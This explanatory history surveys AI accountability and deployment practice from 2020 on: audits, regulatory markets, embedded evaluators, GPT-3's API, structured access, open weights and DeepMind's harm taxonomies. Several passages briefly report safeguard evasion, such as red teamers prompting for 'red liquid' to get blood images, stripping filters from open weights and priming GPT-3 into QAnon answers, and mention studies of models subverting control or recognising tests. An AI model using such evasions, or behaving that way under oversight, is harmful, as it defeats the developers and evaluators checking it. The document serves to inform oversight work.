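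A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones use one to store facial recognition data. In 2020 enclaves existed on ordinary chips but not on the specialised chips that companies increasingly used for AI, and the report recommended developing security features for those too. The slowdown looked tolerable. In one test, a small image-recognition network trained inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and reached 90.8% accuracy instead of 92.4%. Nvidia later built a similar protection into its main AI chips, starting with the H100.

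The report also recommended that at least one lab account in great detail for all the compute behind a single project, because developers had no standard way to report it. This would help researchers compare results. It would also let an auditor who knew a company's total computing power notice if its declared projects did not use it all, and ask what the rest was for. The large labs have since mostly stopped publishing compute figures, although Anthropic's 2026 proposal to report how it divides its compute among different uses would help with this kind of check.

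The tenth mechanism was government funding for academics' computing power. Researchers with no financial interest in a company's claims are well placed to check them, but they couldn't afford to reproduce its largest systems. Companies already gave academics free computing time, but Brundage and colleagues thought this support depended too much on the companies' fortunes. In 2024 the US government began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which helps academics run and study models but has far too little computing power to train a frontier model.

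### Who would audit, and who would pay

Third-party audits were the most ambitious proposal, partly because an auditor could also check whether a company's red teaming and other measures were effective. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and systems that criminals could misuse, but they can also use those reasons as excuses. An outside auditor can examine the private material and report whether the company's claims are true without publishing the material.

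The report described four forms that auditing could take:

- an independent body audits companies, with government backing to police and punish them;
- government agencies do the auditing themselves;
- private expert organisations do it;
- a company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

The audited company, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers would have to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues did not choose among them, and instead recommended a task force to work out how to fund audits, which uses of AI to audit first and how to protect trade secrets. This was the most cautious of their ten recommendations, although audits had the most to offer the public. They insisted that private audits should add to government regulation, not replace it.

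Nonprofits have since taken on much of this work. Elizabeth Barnes, one of the report's OpenAI authors, later founded METR, which evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers in March 2023. METR didn't consider its early evaluations audits, because it had worked under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation would have needed. To address the payment problem, it takes no money for risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, so it still benefits from good relations with them.

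### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed making the audited companies pay for oversight without letting them set the standard. A government would decide what result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch between them. The regulator could demand data, set rules and impose fines. The government would audit the regulators and suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

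Clark and Hadfield thought governments could not keep up by themselves. In 2017 Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion on all the sciences it funds. A profitable market in regulation might attract money and engineers from the labs. Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety and policy staff leaving to form a regulator. OpenAI would no longer pay their salaries, but their company might still depend on it as a customer.

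Clark and Hadfield used delivery drones to illustrate their scheme. A change to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a model misread it. In a famous case, a model labelled an altered photograph of a panda a gibbon with near certainty. Someone could attack a delivery drone in the same way. Under the scheme, a government would set a limit on how often such attacks succeed. A private regulator could test its clients' models against a secret collection of attacks, and the government would run its own attacks to test the regulator.

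To address the danger that companies will hire the most lenient regulator, Clark and Hadfield examined two disasters. Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the organisations whose bonds they rated. With little supervision from the US government, they gave high ratings to the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. In aviation, the American regulator let Boeing manage the staff who certified Boeing's own aircraft. An official investigation found that one government inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work for manufacturers, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

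Clark and Hadfield concluded that private regulation works only if a well-funded government supervises it and can carry out a threat to withdraw a licence. They found some hope in an international scheme for medical devices, under which five countries accept one audit of a manufacturer from any approved auditor. The scheme had 222 manufacturers when it became fully operational in January 2017 and 2,711 by August 2018, but they admitted it was too early to know whether it made devices safer.

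A market of competing regulators suits drones better than frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that such competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of system. A regulator whose only client is one of those companies can hardly afford to lose it, and a government can't easily close the only regulator that understands the technology.

Clark and Hadfield restated the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adding that lawmakers had concentrated on a list of new harms from AI and neglected how it would disrupt existing regulation in areas like banking and health care. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a similar structure in which the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Clark and Hadfield wanted to require companies to buy regulation, but certification under the bill would be voluntary, and certified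 developers would get some protection from lawsuits.

### What checking can't do

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged two further limits in 2020. People may not check a claim even when they can, since consumers who say they value privacy often choose convenience. And when someone shows a claim to be false, the people it harmed may lack the power to change anything. The researchers wrote that regulation would be needed for this reason, and also to make developers provide evidence in the first place.

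Another weakness is that a company chooses which claims to make. It can earn a good record by keeping modest promises while making no checkable promise about its riskiest work. The ten recommendations were also not binding, even on OpenAI and Google, which had employed a quarter of the authors.

### Assurance levels

After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what such audits should look like. Seven of the 48 authors had also worked on the 2020 report, but this time none listed a frontier AI company as an affiliation. Several worked for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for companies that might profit from demand for audits, so they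 also had a stake in the subject, though a different one from OpenAI's.

They corrected the weakness about who chooses the claims. Auditors would check what a company had said, but would also judge its conduct against the law, its own policies and industry best practice, using measures the auditors could define themselves. They would examine the whole company, including its security, how it made decisions about safety, and models it used only internally. The risks to cover were deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

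Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of different depth. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. The paper recommended this level as the minimum for all frontier developers. Level 2 requires more private information and a view of the whole company, and the paper recommended that the leading labs aim for it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

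The labels would help because a company can advertise that outsiders have "evaluated" its model whether they spent an afternoon or a year on it. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues wanted disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also wanted a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. This arrangement would be close to Clark and Hadfield's plan for supervising private checkers.

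### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is inadequate because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and because many risks depend on the company's own controls as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

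Critics doubted that evaluators friendly with developers could check them properly. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not, because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair, but few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have worked at or alongside the labs.

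On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work under the new arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. It also states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The METR team had six people, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, who had led GPT-2's staged release and was now Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation.

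Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions. The older terms were worse on paper. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to block its publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, so they had seen little that it would want to hide. METR had much better access for its November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, which Anthropic redacted heavily.

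More access can therefore leave readers with less they can check. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them, so readers at least knew what kind of gap they faced. METR also explained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had to trust METR's reading instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement if METR is independent, which is why Gyges's objection matters.

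Redaction is sometimes lighter. METR ran an earlier pilot from February to March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements limit what each may study:

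- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Apollo has six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, during training and testing and when OpenAI's staff use them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.

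Apollo Research insisted on the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Its general method is close to that of the 2020 report. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and warned that this might achieve little if the findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

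Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four organisations were good choices and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord it had signed in September, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He hoped the pilot would be a first step towards that pledge. No law requires the access, so OpenAI can decide whether to invite the evaluators back after the pilots end.

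## From releasing models to controlling access, 2020 to 2022

Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 in 2019 could keep it, whatever OpenAI later learned about its dangers. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-3 by keeping the weights private and offering access through an API, which it launched in June 2020.

GPT-3 suited this arrangement because it needed less adapting than earlier models. Developers usually had to train a copy of GPT-2 further to make it do a particular job, but with GPT-3 they often only had to write a good prompt, the text a user gives a model to continue. If the prompt asked for French translations and gave an example, GPT-3 would try to translate the next phrase. GPT-3 also had 175 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people could not have run their own copy.

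### Why OpenAI kept the weights

The API began in about January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own staff, according to an employee Shevlane interviewed for his thesis. Researchers had noticed that the more colleagues tried the company's big models, the more they discovered about them. People soon realised that the tool might be good enough to sell, and Microsoft's 2019 investment gave OpenAI a reason to show it could make money.

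OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons in its announcement for not publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that publishing them would mostly have benefited larger companies. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing a customer's access. It repeated the points about money and misuse in a later submission to the US government on open weights.

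All of these reasons favoured keeping the weights, so it is hard to tell from the decision which of them mattered most. A company that cared only about revenue or only about misuse would have done the same. Shevlane thought the API worked as a strategy against misuse, but he did not claim that OpenAI's leaders had designed it as one.

OpenAI's commercial aims and its caution did conflict over publicity. Some staff worried that drawing attention to GPT-3 would speed up the race towards AGI. They delayed the research paper by months, then published what one of them called "a really big, dull paper" in May 2020 without a blog post. But OpenAI needed customers for its product, and in July early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Worldwide searches for its name rose sharply.

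### Reviewing, monitoring and cutting off

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to a small group of approved customers and put others on a waiting list. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application built on the model. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was, and how the developer would deal with misuse. Above all, they asked how open-ended it was, because an application that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject would in effect have given its users GPT-3 without OpenAI's rules.

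Developers could use the prompt to limit what an application did. Shevlane gave the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The developer's program inserts each question into a template containing sample answers, including one that politely declines a question about politics, and GPT-3 tends to follow the pattern. OpenAI could check automatically that the template was still in the prompt.

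OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Its guidelines also covered risks that had rarely been discussed with GPT-2, including medical diagnosis and sorting people by protected characteristics such as race. Shevlane attributes this to people thinking hardest about the risks they can do something about. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide when to publish a bigger version, whereas with the API it could refuse one use and allow another.

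Enforcing the rules was harder because GPT-3 produced so much text. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using it to generate 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would have taken about 37,500 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI therefore relied on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, including one that looked for political content. Its staff also asked for test accounts on developers' applications and tried to make the applications misbehave.

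Shevlane's thesis describes how OpenAI's monitoring caught misuse of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

The other case was Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate who used GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 to write self-help blog posts, which he presented as human writing. He had no account, so a doctoral student ran his prompts for him. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr stopped after two weeks by choice, not because OpenAI noticed. The text was harmless, and OpenAI could not see from its servers that he was passing it off as human writing, so a propagandist could go undetected in the same way.

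In November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list and let anyone in a supported country sign up, crediting its progress on safeguards, which by then included a free content filter for developers (OpenAI, 2021). It also listed nine kinds of content that users must not knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable material. Developers still needed approval before launching an application until March 2023, when OpenAI dropped that requirement, citing better automated monitoring.

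### Shevlane's theory of structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) developed a general theory from this practice. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, and argued that it needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who can use the system, what they can use it for, and what it will do. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing those limits by altering the system or building another version of it.

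Neither set of measures works alone. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but publishes the weights, a user can train it further until it stops refusing. Even if the developer vets everyone who receives a copy, any of them can pass it on.

Shevlane's central point was that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who gives out the file is sharing information, while an API lets people use the tool without having the file. He thought that withholding part of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it, because they worried about offensive replies. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had all of it.

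Shevlane didn't count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. OpenAI had to guess the risks of each larger version from how people used the smaller ones, and could not reverse any step. With an API, it could watch people use the largest model and change the rules afterwards. But a company that bans a use it previously allowed will lose or annoy paying customers, so Shevlane expected AI developers to ask customers to alter their applications instead, as OpenAI did with AI Dungeon.

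He also considered models that have to run on the user's own hardware, such as those in self-driving cars. Developers can encrypt the weights or make a model fail if anyone alters it, but he thought these protections were weaker because the user controls the machine.

### Testing GPT-3 on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers who had studied GPT-2 tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's programme for academics. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found GPT-3 much easier than GPT-2 to adapt for extremist purposes. They had trained GPT-2 on the manifestos of mass killers for 10 to 12 hours, and it could then write only in that style. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt, and could also imitate forum discussions and produce antisemitic comments in Russian.

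Their clearest test concerned QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a supposed government insider. When the researchers asked whether the insider was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3 replied that there was no evidence for it. After they put three conspiratorial answers into the prompt, it answered yes. They published examples from their first or second attempt rather than choosing the worst of hundreds.

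McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 without safeguards. But they tested only what the model could write, and didn't test whether an extremist could get an account or avoid detection. They also didn't measure whether the text would persuade anyone, and suggested a survey to do so as a next step.

### What OpenAI said it had learned

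In March 2022 Brundage, Krueger and six colleagues published OpenAI's own account, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. The company had designed its rules and detection systems mainly for the dangers it expected, such as political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, malware. It had since stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

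OpenAI's staff also admitted mistakes. They had capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. The staff came to think that short posts boosting a misleading story might be the bigger danger. They had also filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than they might have, because they first saw the model as an internal research project. They had been slow to act on some misuse because they had no clear policy about it.

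This is better evidence than OpenAI's forum monitoring for GPT-2, since the company could see what people were doing with the model, but it covers only the misuse OpenAI caught. Spam and racist role-play are easier to recognise than competent propaganda, as Porr's blog showed. OpenAI also gave no breakdown of the cases, saying it was exploring ways to share statistics. Shevlane similarly complained that OpenAI knew what every application did but had never published an analysis, which would have told social scientists much more than guesses about what could go wrong.

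### The hazard analysis for Codex

In 2021 OpenAI applied hazard analysis, a method used in industries such as aviation, to Codex, the model behind GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. It first published the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), partly to encourage other labs to do the same. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues explained the method in detail in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

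A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong and rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. Aircraft engineers already know roughly what their aircraft can do, but nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues began by testing its abilities. Codex could handle two or three interacting variables but struggled with four or more, and it could not reliably write programs that do several things at once.

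They rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Each combination led to a decision. They published three examples, with the expected effect of safeguards such as usage rules, filters and documentation:

| Hazard | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
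| Codex writes code that discriminates against some groups | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has bugs | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

The weapons hazard got a tolerable rating only because Codex was not capable enough to make it likely. If a later model made the hazard "occasional" (C) instead of "improbable" (E), the rating would become 1C and OpenAI would have to stop operations. The assessment therefore has to be repeated for each new model, and Khlaaf and colleagues recommended continuous testing.

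The table also shows where the method depends on the company. Safeguards reduced the risk from the two likelier hazards, but senior managers at the company selling the product still had to decide whether to accept what remained. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law to do the analysis, but did not ask for anyone from outside the company.

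### DALL·E 2 and the joint practices

In spring 2022 OpenAI released DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. With it came a system card, a document describing the system's abilities, its known risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Mishkin, Brundage and Krueger, who had worked on the Codex analysis, helped write it. Outside red teamers had found ways round the safeguards, for example by asking for red liquid when they wanted blood. The card also recorded that the system tended to reproduce stereotypes about who does which job.

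OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E gradually. According to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), it started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then added up to 1,000 people a week. By September there was no waiting list, and more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day.

AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere copied the approach, selling access to their own models under rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's name in its terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter. In June 2022 the three companies published *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022), which advised developers to ban harmful uses and enforce the ban, test models and document their weaknesses, publish what they learn, and treat output reviewers decently. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the document.

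None of the recommendations was specific enough to be a verifiable claim of the kind Brundage and his co-authors had proposed two years earlier. A company could say it had "comprehensive" evaluations, and nobody could show otherwise. Percy Liang of Stanford praised the statement but wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society, and said the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

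### Who decides, and who can look inside

Shevlane took seriously the objection that an API lets a company decide what millions of people may do with a powerful technology while profiting from their use. But he thought that publishing the weights would not solve this problem, because everyone would be free to use the model as they liked but nobody would gain any say over how others used it. He also doubted that the least powerful people would benefit most. For instance, an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss, even if it is easy to download.

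Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggested putting decisions about access under outside control, with governments setting rules or a neutral third party deciding which uses to allow. This answers the objection in principle, but in 2022 no such body existed and OpenAI made the decisions itself.

Researchers had a different complaint. The API gave far more of them access than the GPT-2 partnerships had, and they used it to study GPT-3's truthfulness, its mathematics and its bias against Muslims. Users also found that it could program better than OpenAI's own staff had realised. But quotas limited how many experiments they could run, and they could not see several things that matter for understanding a model:

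- the weights, or the activity inside the model as it processes text;
- the training data, without which nobody can tell whether a clever answer is new or copied;
- earlier versions from the middle of training, which would show when an ability appeared.

Shevlane thought developers could fix much of this without releasing the model. For example, a researcher could send in a program, and the developer could run it on the weights and return the results.

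### Open models

Structured access works only if people can't get an equally good model without the restrictions. Copies of GPT-2 had appeared within months, but GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Connor Leahy, who had decided not to publish his version of GPT-2, now wanted an open GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study its dangers. He helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in summer 2021 and a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. The larger model was only a ninth the size of GPT-3. Google could not lend the group enough computing power, and a global chip shortage delayed the machines the group planned to use instead.

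One OpenAI employee had told Shevlane that the company's lead would last "a year, at best", but it lasted about two. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. In July BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, released the similarly large BLOOM for anyone to download.

Irene Solaiman, who had led GPT-2's staged release, arranged the options on a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels:

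| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Larger versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app | DALL·E 2 at first |
| API | Access through their own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything else | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

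Outsiders can study and audit a more open system more easily, but its developer has less control over it. Solaiman found that large companies had mostly become more closed since GPT-2, while the most open systems came from groups founded to be open. She worked for Hugging Face, which hosts open models, but she did not recommend one level of openness for all systems. She wanted safeguards at every level and outside experts involved in release decisions.

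Stable Diffusion, an image generator, showed how quickly a system can move along the scale. Its developers planned to offer it through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened. Its safety filter mainly blocked sexual images and let through violent ones, and anyone running their own copy could remove it. People whom OpenAI had refused could now use Stable Diffusion instead. The developers of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion attached licences forbidding harmful uses, but could not see what people did with their copies.

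OpenAI's controls did keep GPT-3's abilities from most would-be abusers for about two years, and running a model of that size still took expensive hardware. But a developer's rules govern only its own model, so they become less useful as open models catch up.

### Open weights and the release pause

By 2025 commercial pressure no longer favoured keeping every model closed. In January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models (Fortune, 2025). Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or its API.

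In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Its researchers expected some users to remove the safeguards, so they tried it themselves. They trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This is a sensible test for an open release because it measures the model a determined abuser would have, but it can justify publishing a model only if that model is behind the frontier.

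The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the rules that American labs set for their own customers don't apply to them. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one of the few controls that still work after a model is downloaded, though a user with enough data and computing power could try to train the knowledge back in.

At the same time, the leading American labs were becoming less sure of their own controls. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic keeps its weights private, monitors its customers and can cut them off, so it already had the main protections in Shevlane's theory. The pause suggests it no longer trusts these protections to contain its newest models. Pausing gives Anthropic time to improve its filters, but open-weight developers are only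 months behind and have not promised to do the same.

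## DeepMind's taxonomies of language model harms, 2021 to 2022

DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021 but did not let outsiders use it. Alongside its paper on the model, it published a long study of how such models could hurt people, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which described 21 risks in six areas. All 23 authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation. They included Sean Legassick, who had helped lead the company's old ethics unit, and Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, who had written some of its earlier papers on ethics.

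A taxonomy of harms sorts them into categories. It helps developers check that they haven't overlooked any, and lets researchers break a vague worry about ethics into problems small enough to work on. It also helps researchers notice when fixing one problem makes another worse.

Weidinger and colleagues drew on sociotechnical studies, which treat a technology and its users as a single system, so that harm depends on the users and setting as well as the model. For example, they argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it. Suppose users ask each model 1,000 questions. The more accurate model gives 10 wrong answers, and if its users act on nine answers in ten, they act on about nine of the wrong ones. The less accurate model gives 500 wrong answers, but users who distrust it may act on only one answer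 in a hundred, and so on about five of the wrong ones. Testing the models without users would make the more accurate one look safer.

### The six areas

| Area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces the prejudices and insults in its training text | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
| Information hazards | The model reveals private or dangerous facts that its training text contains or implies | The Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers |
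| Misinformation | The model learns which words are likely, and likely statements can be false | GPT-3 tended to answer "America" when the right answer was an obscure place in Namibia |
| Malicious uses | Someone deliberately uses the model to do harm | A fraudster has the model write to a victim in the style of a relative |
| Human-computer interaction | People trust a program that talks like a person | In one study, people told a human-like chatbot more private information than a machine-like one |
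| Automation, access and environment | Widespread use benefits some groups at the expense of others | A model imitates writers closely enough to take their readers without breaching copyright |

Misinformation has the least obvious mechanism, because even a model trained only on true sentences can write false ones. A model that has read "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well produce "Leila owns a cat". "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are nearly identical as patterns of words. Some sentences, such as "the sun is shining", are true only at certain times and places, which the training text often doesn't record.

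Weidinger and colleagues labelled 11 of the risks "observed" and 10 "anticipated". In June 2022 they presented a shorter version at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, made this distinction the basis for arranging each area. They gave evidence and possible remedies for the observed risks but only outlined the anticipated ones. (They still counted 21 risks, though their headings add up to 20.)

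The 2022 version reclassified disinformation from an anticipated risk to an observed one. Part of the evidence was Liam Porr's GPT-3 blog, which Weidinger and colleagues described as fake news, although it gave self-help advice. They also cited research in which people couldn't tell a model's fake news from the human-written kind. Neither was a disinformation campaign. For this risk, "observed" meant that someone had shown what a model could do, which is weaker evidence than a case of harm.

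### A medical chatbot

The taxonomy is easier to judge when applied to one product. For example, a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their symptoms could go wrong in all six areas.

Patients might get worse help because of the language they speak. In an invented dialogue from 2021, a model explains in English that dolphins are mammals, but when asked in Czech it replies that it doesn't know. A chatbot trained on medical records might repeat one patient's details to another, or reveal a grave diagnosis to someone who is alone. It might also give false reassurance. In another invented dialogue, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, which can be signs of an aneurysm, and the model says he is probably hungover. In a real case, a chatbot based on GPT-3 answered "I think you should" when medical practitioners asked it whether a fictitious patient should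 kill themselves.

A criminal could use the same technology to pose as a clinic and collect bank details. The chatbot might claim to be a qualified therapist, and a lonely user might believe it. Patients without a good internet connection would not benefit, and the clinic's telephone staff might end up checking the chatbot's answers and working faster than before.

A developer who had thought only about accuracy would therefore find five more areas to check. But the taxonomy gives much less help with deciding whether to launch the chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues left out the benefits, and a patient who can't see a doctor might be better off with a fallible chatbot than with nothing. They also left out risks specific to particular applications, which a hospital would care about most, such as the program failing to pass emergencies to a nurse. The harms also combine. The man with the aneurysm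 stays at home because the answer was wrong and because he trusted it, so his case belongs to two areas.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) similarly criticized existing taxonomies for identifying categories of harm without documenting the conditions in which a risk becomes a harm. It proposed a shared collection of cards that developers could use to match risks to a particular model or application.

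### The price of a cleaner model

In September 2021, three months before the taxonomy appeared, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, reported the results of DeepMind's attempt to reduce a single risk, that a model would produce toxic text. The paper defined toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

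DeepMind researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages and tried three ways to make its output less toxic. They removed toxic documents from the training data, rejected toxic outputs, and steered the model away from toxic language during text generation. They scored the results for toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used program from Google's Jigsaw unit.

By this measure the methods worked very well. Given a harmless opening to continue, the untreated model had a 44% chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts. Strictly filtering the training data reduced the chance to 17%, and also filtering the outputs reduced it to 1%.

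Human raters agreed that the treated models were less toxic, but they judged most of the text that Perspective API still scored as very toxic to be harmless. Words that name a group of people often raised the score. Of the texts from the strictly filtered model that Perspective API scored as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay".

Welbl and colleagues had used the same program to filter the training data, and the strictest filter removed 78% of the documents. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised prediction error more for passages about actresses than for passages about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white Americans' English. Among the ethnic groups tested, error rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

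*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), by a separate group of researchers, had already reported that detoxified models became worse at understanding and completing text in African-American English.

Loss can also hide the damage, as Welbl and colleagues showed with a short piece of mathematics. Suppose that an output filter lets through at least a fraction ε of the attempts to write any given text. The filter can then reduce the probability of that text to no less than ε times what it was. Since researchers average loss over the *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, the loss per token rises by at most

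−(ln ε) / *n*.

A filter that blocked 99 out of every 100 texts about women would hardly affect the loss, raising it by at most 0.046 per token on a 100-token text. The gap in loss between the two groups of tweets was 0.76 before any filtering. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is fair, although a large one is good evidence of bias.

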